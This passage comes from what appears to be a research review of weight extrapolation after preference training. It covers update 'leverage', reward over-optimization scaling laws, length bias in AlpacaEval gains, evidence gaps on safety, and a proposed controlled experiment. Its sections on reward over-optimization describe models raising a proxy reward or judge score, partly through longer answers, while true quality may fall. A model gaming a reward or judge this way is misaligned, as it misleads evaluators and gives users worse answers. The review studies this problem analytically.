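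*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) separately measures what later steps contribute. It takes the change in a model's next-token probabilities, in KL divergence, that a weight change causes and divides it by the change that a random weight change of the same size causes. Shiromani calls this ratio leverage. Leverage fell during most DPO runs as the weights moved further from their start. In two re-runs of the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B, it fell from about 3,300 to about 1,500. In pretraining, the extreme case, the net weight change over 30,000 steps or more affected predictions on ordinary prose about as little as a random change would.

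A growing share of noise in Δθ would explain the falling leverage. But leverage measures how much the outputs change, not whether they improve, so the later steps may also be small refinements that people value.

Reinforcement learning provides similar tentative evidence. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, RELEX forecasts that kept only one direction per weight matrix roughly matched full training.

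This explanation works best for runs that stop early. A finished model's Δθ already contains the faults from the whole run, and extrapolation enlarges them, so the gain can't come from leaving them out. For the twelve released models, short training and biased measurement are more likely causes of the gain.

### Reward over-optimization

Over-optimization happens when a model's score on a proxy for preference keeps rising while the quality that the proxy stands for gets worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2023 in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human raters, and they optimised against proxy models trained on its preferences. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, *From RLHF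 to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a formula of the form

gold reward = d₀ + d₁√KL − d₂KL

which peaks where √KL = d₁/(2d₂). In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in DPO. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the pattern has persisted across RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished answers.

Extrapolation adds optimization pressure, so the same thing could happen past θ1. For small moves, √KL grows in proportion to the total multiple γ, and the formula above becomes a parabola in γ. Reward along the extrapolation line would have that shape even with a perfect measure of preference, because the slope flattens. So a reward that rises and then falls as α increases is not by itself evidence of over-optimization. Over-optimization would show up as a reward score that keeps rising after people have begun to like the answers less.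 In the zephyr searches, human preference may have peaked at a smaller α than the reward score did.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold reward that selection against a proxy could reach grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They conclude that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. By that rule, a reward model's rising score doesn't justify a larger α unless the reward model was trained on enough comparisons. Their tests reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train new language models.

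Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks answers correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation strengthens.

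Longer answers may explain some of the ExPO gains. Across eight zephyr runs with different durations, learning rates and optimizers, the rank correlation between reward and average answer length after extrapolation is 0.93. Of these, the AdaGrad run had both the highest reward (6.25) and the longest answers (603 tokens). Length alone can't explain that reward, because two other runs, trained on length-sorted data, averaged more than 800 tokens per answer and scored only 4.69 and 5.11. Longer answers may also be better up to a point, but the length correction removed about half of the released models' average gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the uncorrected score does inflate the gains. No published result shows how much of the other half would remain after correcting for formatting, tone and other features that GPT-4 may overvalue.

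Choosing α with several reward models instead of one would reduce this risk. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why averaging reward models (ensembling) limits reward hacking. Ensembling would help less if all the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences.

### Under-optimised for what

Calling aligned models under-optimised can mean that they fall short on a reward model's score, human preference or safety. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

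The evidence is strong for reward models. Small steps past θ1 raised the average score that RM-Mistral-7B gave to nearly every model Zheng and colleagues tried. But this is also the weakest of the claims, because RM-Mistral-7B was not used to train the released models, and a model perfectly optimised for one measure of preference can usually still improve on another.

The evidence that people prefer the extrapolated answers is indirect. GPT-4 preferred them even after the length correction, and rankings by length-controlled win rate agree closely with human votes across models. A model judge can also agree with people about as often as they agree with one another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a GPT-5-nano judge with three annotators on 60 engineering questions and 60 cooking questions.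 The judge agreed with the annotators 62% to 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. However, a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate on answers that a search has pushed toward high scores from a related reward model. People would probably prefer some of the extrapolated models, but no published study has tested this with human raters.

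The gains provide almost no evidence about safety. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench hardly test it, and the closest direct test, in *LoX*, started from a model that already refused nearly every harmful request. Karouzos and colleagues show that the same algorithm can improve helpfulness and safety by very different amounts. In one setting, KTO raised OLMo 3 7B's helpfulness win rate from 60.7% to 63.1%. Training the same base model separately on safety comparisons raised the share of its answers that passed a moderation filter from 35.9% to 99.8%. A model near 100% has almost no room to improve on that measure, however helpful it is.

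Liu's higher harmlessness scores show that some harmlessness training helps, but they don't show that such training had stopped short. For both Llama models, the search for the best weights left the harmlessness-trained copy out of the average and then added half of its weight difference, so the final model had moved only halfway along the harmlessness direction.

### Current models

The twelve released models date from 2023 and 2024, and preference training was the last stage for all of them. Current post-training often relies on long reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with preference training before or after it. The general argument still applies because these stages also change the weights very little, though the specific values of α probably don't.

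Even among DPO models, the same relative step can have very different effects. Shiromani measured a leverage of 378 for the DPO step of Zephyr 7B, between 3,304 and 6,165 for the two in OLMo 3, and 22,570 for the one in Tülu 3. Preregistered tests of newer models at α = 0.5 were inconclusive. On one mathematics benchmark, 10 of the 21 trained models scored below their starting checkpoints before any extrapolation, apparently because the raw prompts didn't suit them. Shiromani cites an anonymous 2026 submission, *Back to the weights*, in which gains peaked at α = 0.05 and faded by 0.5.

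In long reinforcement learning runs, leverage doesn't decline in the same way. It stayed between 480 and 620 from step 200 to step 2,600 of OLMo 2 1B's run, which fits the fairly straight paths that other groups have measured. Extrapolation may therefore still be useful late in such a run. But in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, accuracy rose and then fell as the extrapolation distance grew, and in the *RISE* run only strengths up to 0.2 were safe at every checkpoint. A finished reasoning model probably has some room for useful extrapolation, but probably not much.

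Scores are more reliable when a program checks the answers, because they don't depend on a reward model's biases. Extrapolation can still raise these scores just by making answers easier to parse or short enough to fit within a token limit.

### An experiment that could decide

The three explanations predict different results for a comparison that nobody has published. A developer would start from one recent SFT checkpoint and give two methods the same total compute. For the first method, the developer would use all of it on ordinary DPO, tuning β, the learning rate and the number of steps together. For the second, the developer would use part of it on the same kind of search and the rest on choosing α. People who don't know which model wrote which answer would then compare answers from the best model each method produced.

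Parts of this design exist already. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tried four learning rates for every β on UltraFeedback, kept the best, and plotted length-controlled win rate against KL divergence. Adding extrapolated models to such a plot would help separate the two explanations even before any human ratings. The extrapolated models should fall on the tuned models' curve if training only stops too early, and above it, with better answers at the same divergence, if extrapolation gives a cleaner direction.

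Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final rankings at 0.63 to 0.90, so the search could drop poor settings early. Because they published their settings and scores but not their checkpoints, someone would have to train the models again. Several random seeds per setting would also help, since their grid has only one.

The human evaluation is feasible unless the difference is tiny. Detecting a 55% preference for one model takes about 780 independent comparisons, and detecting a 52% preference takes about 4,900, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection. A tie with the tuned baseline would suggest that training stops short, and a clear win for extrapolation would suggest a cleaner direction. If reward models and language-model judges preferred the extrapolated answers and people did not, the gain would come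 from the automated scoring rather than from better answers. Harmful requests would need separate ratings, because a preference for one model's ordinary answers is weak evidence of what it refuses.
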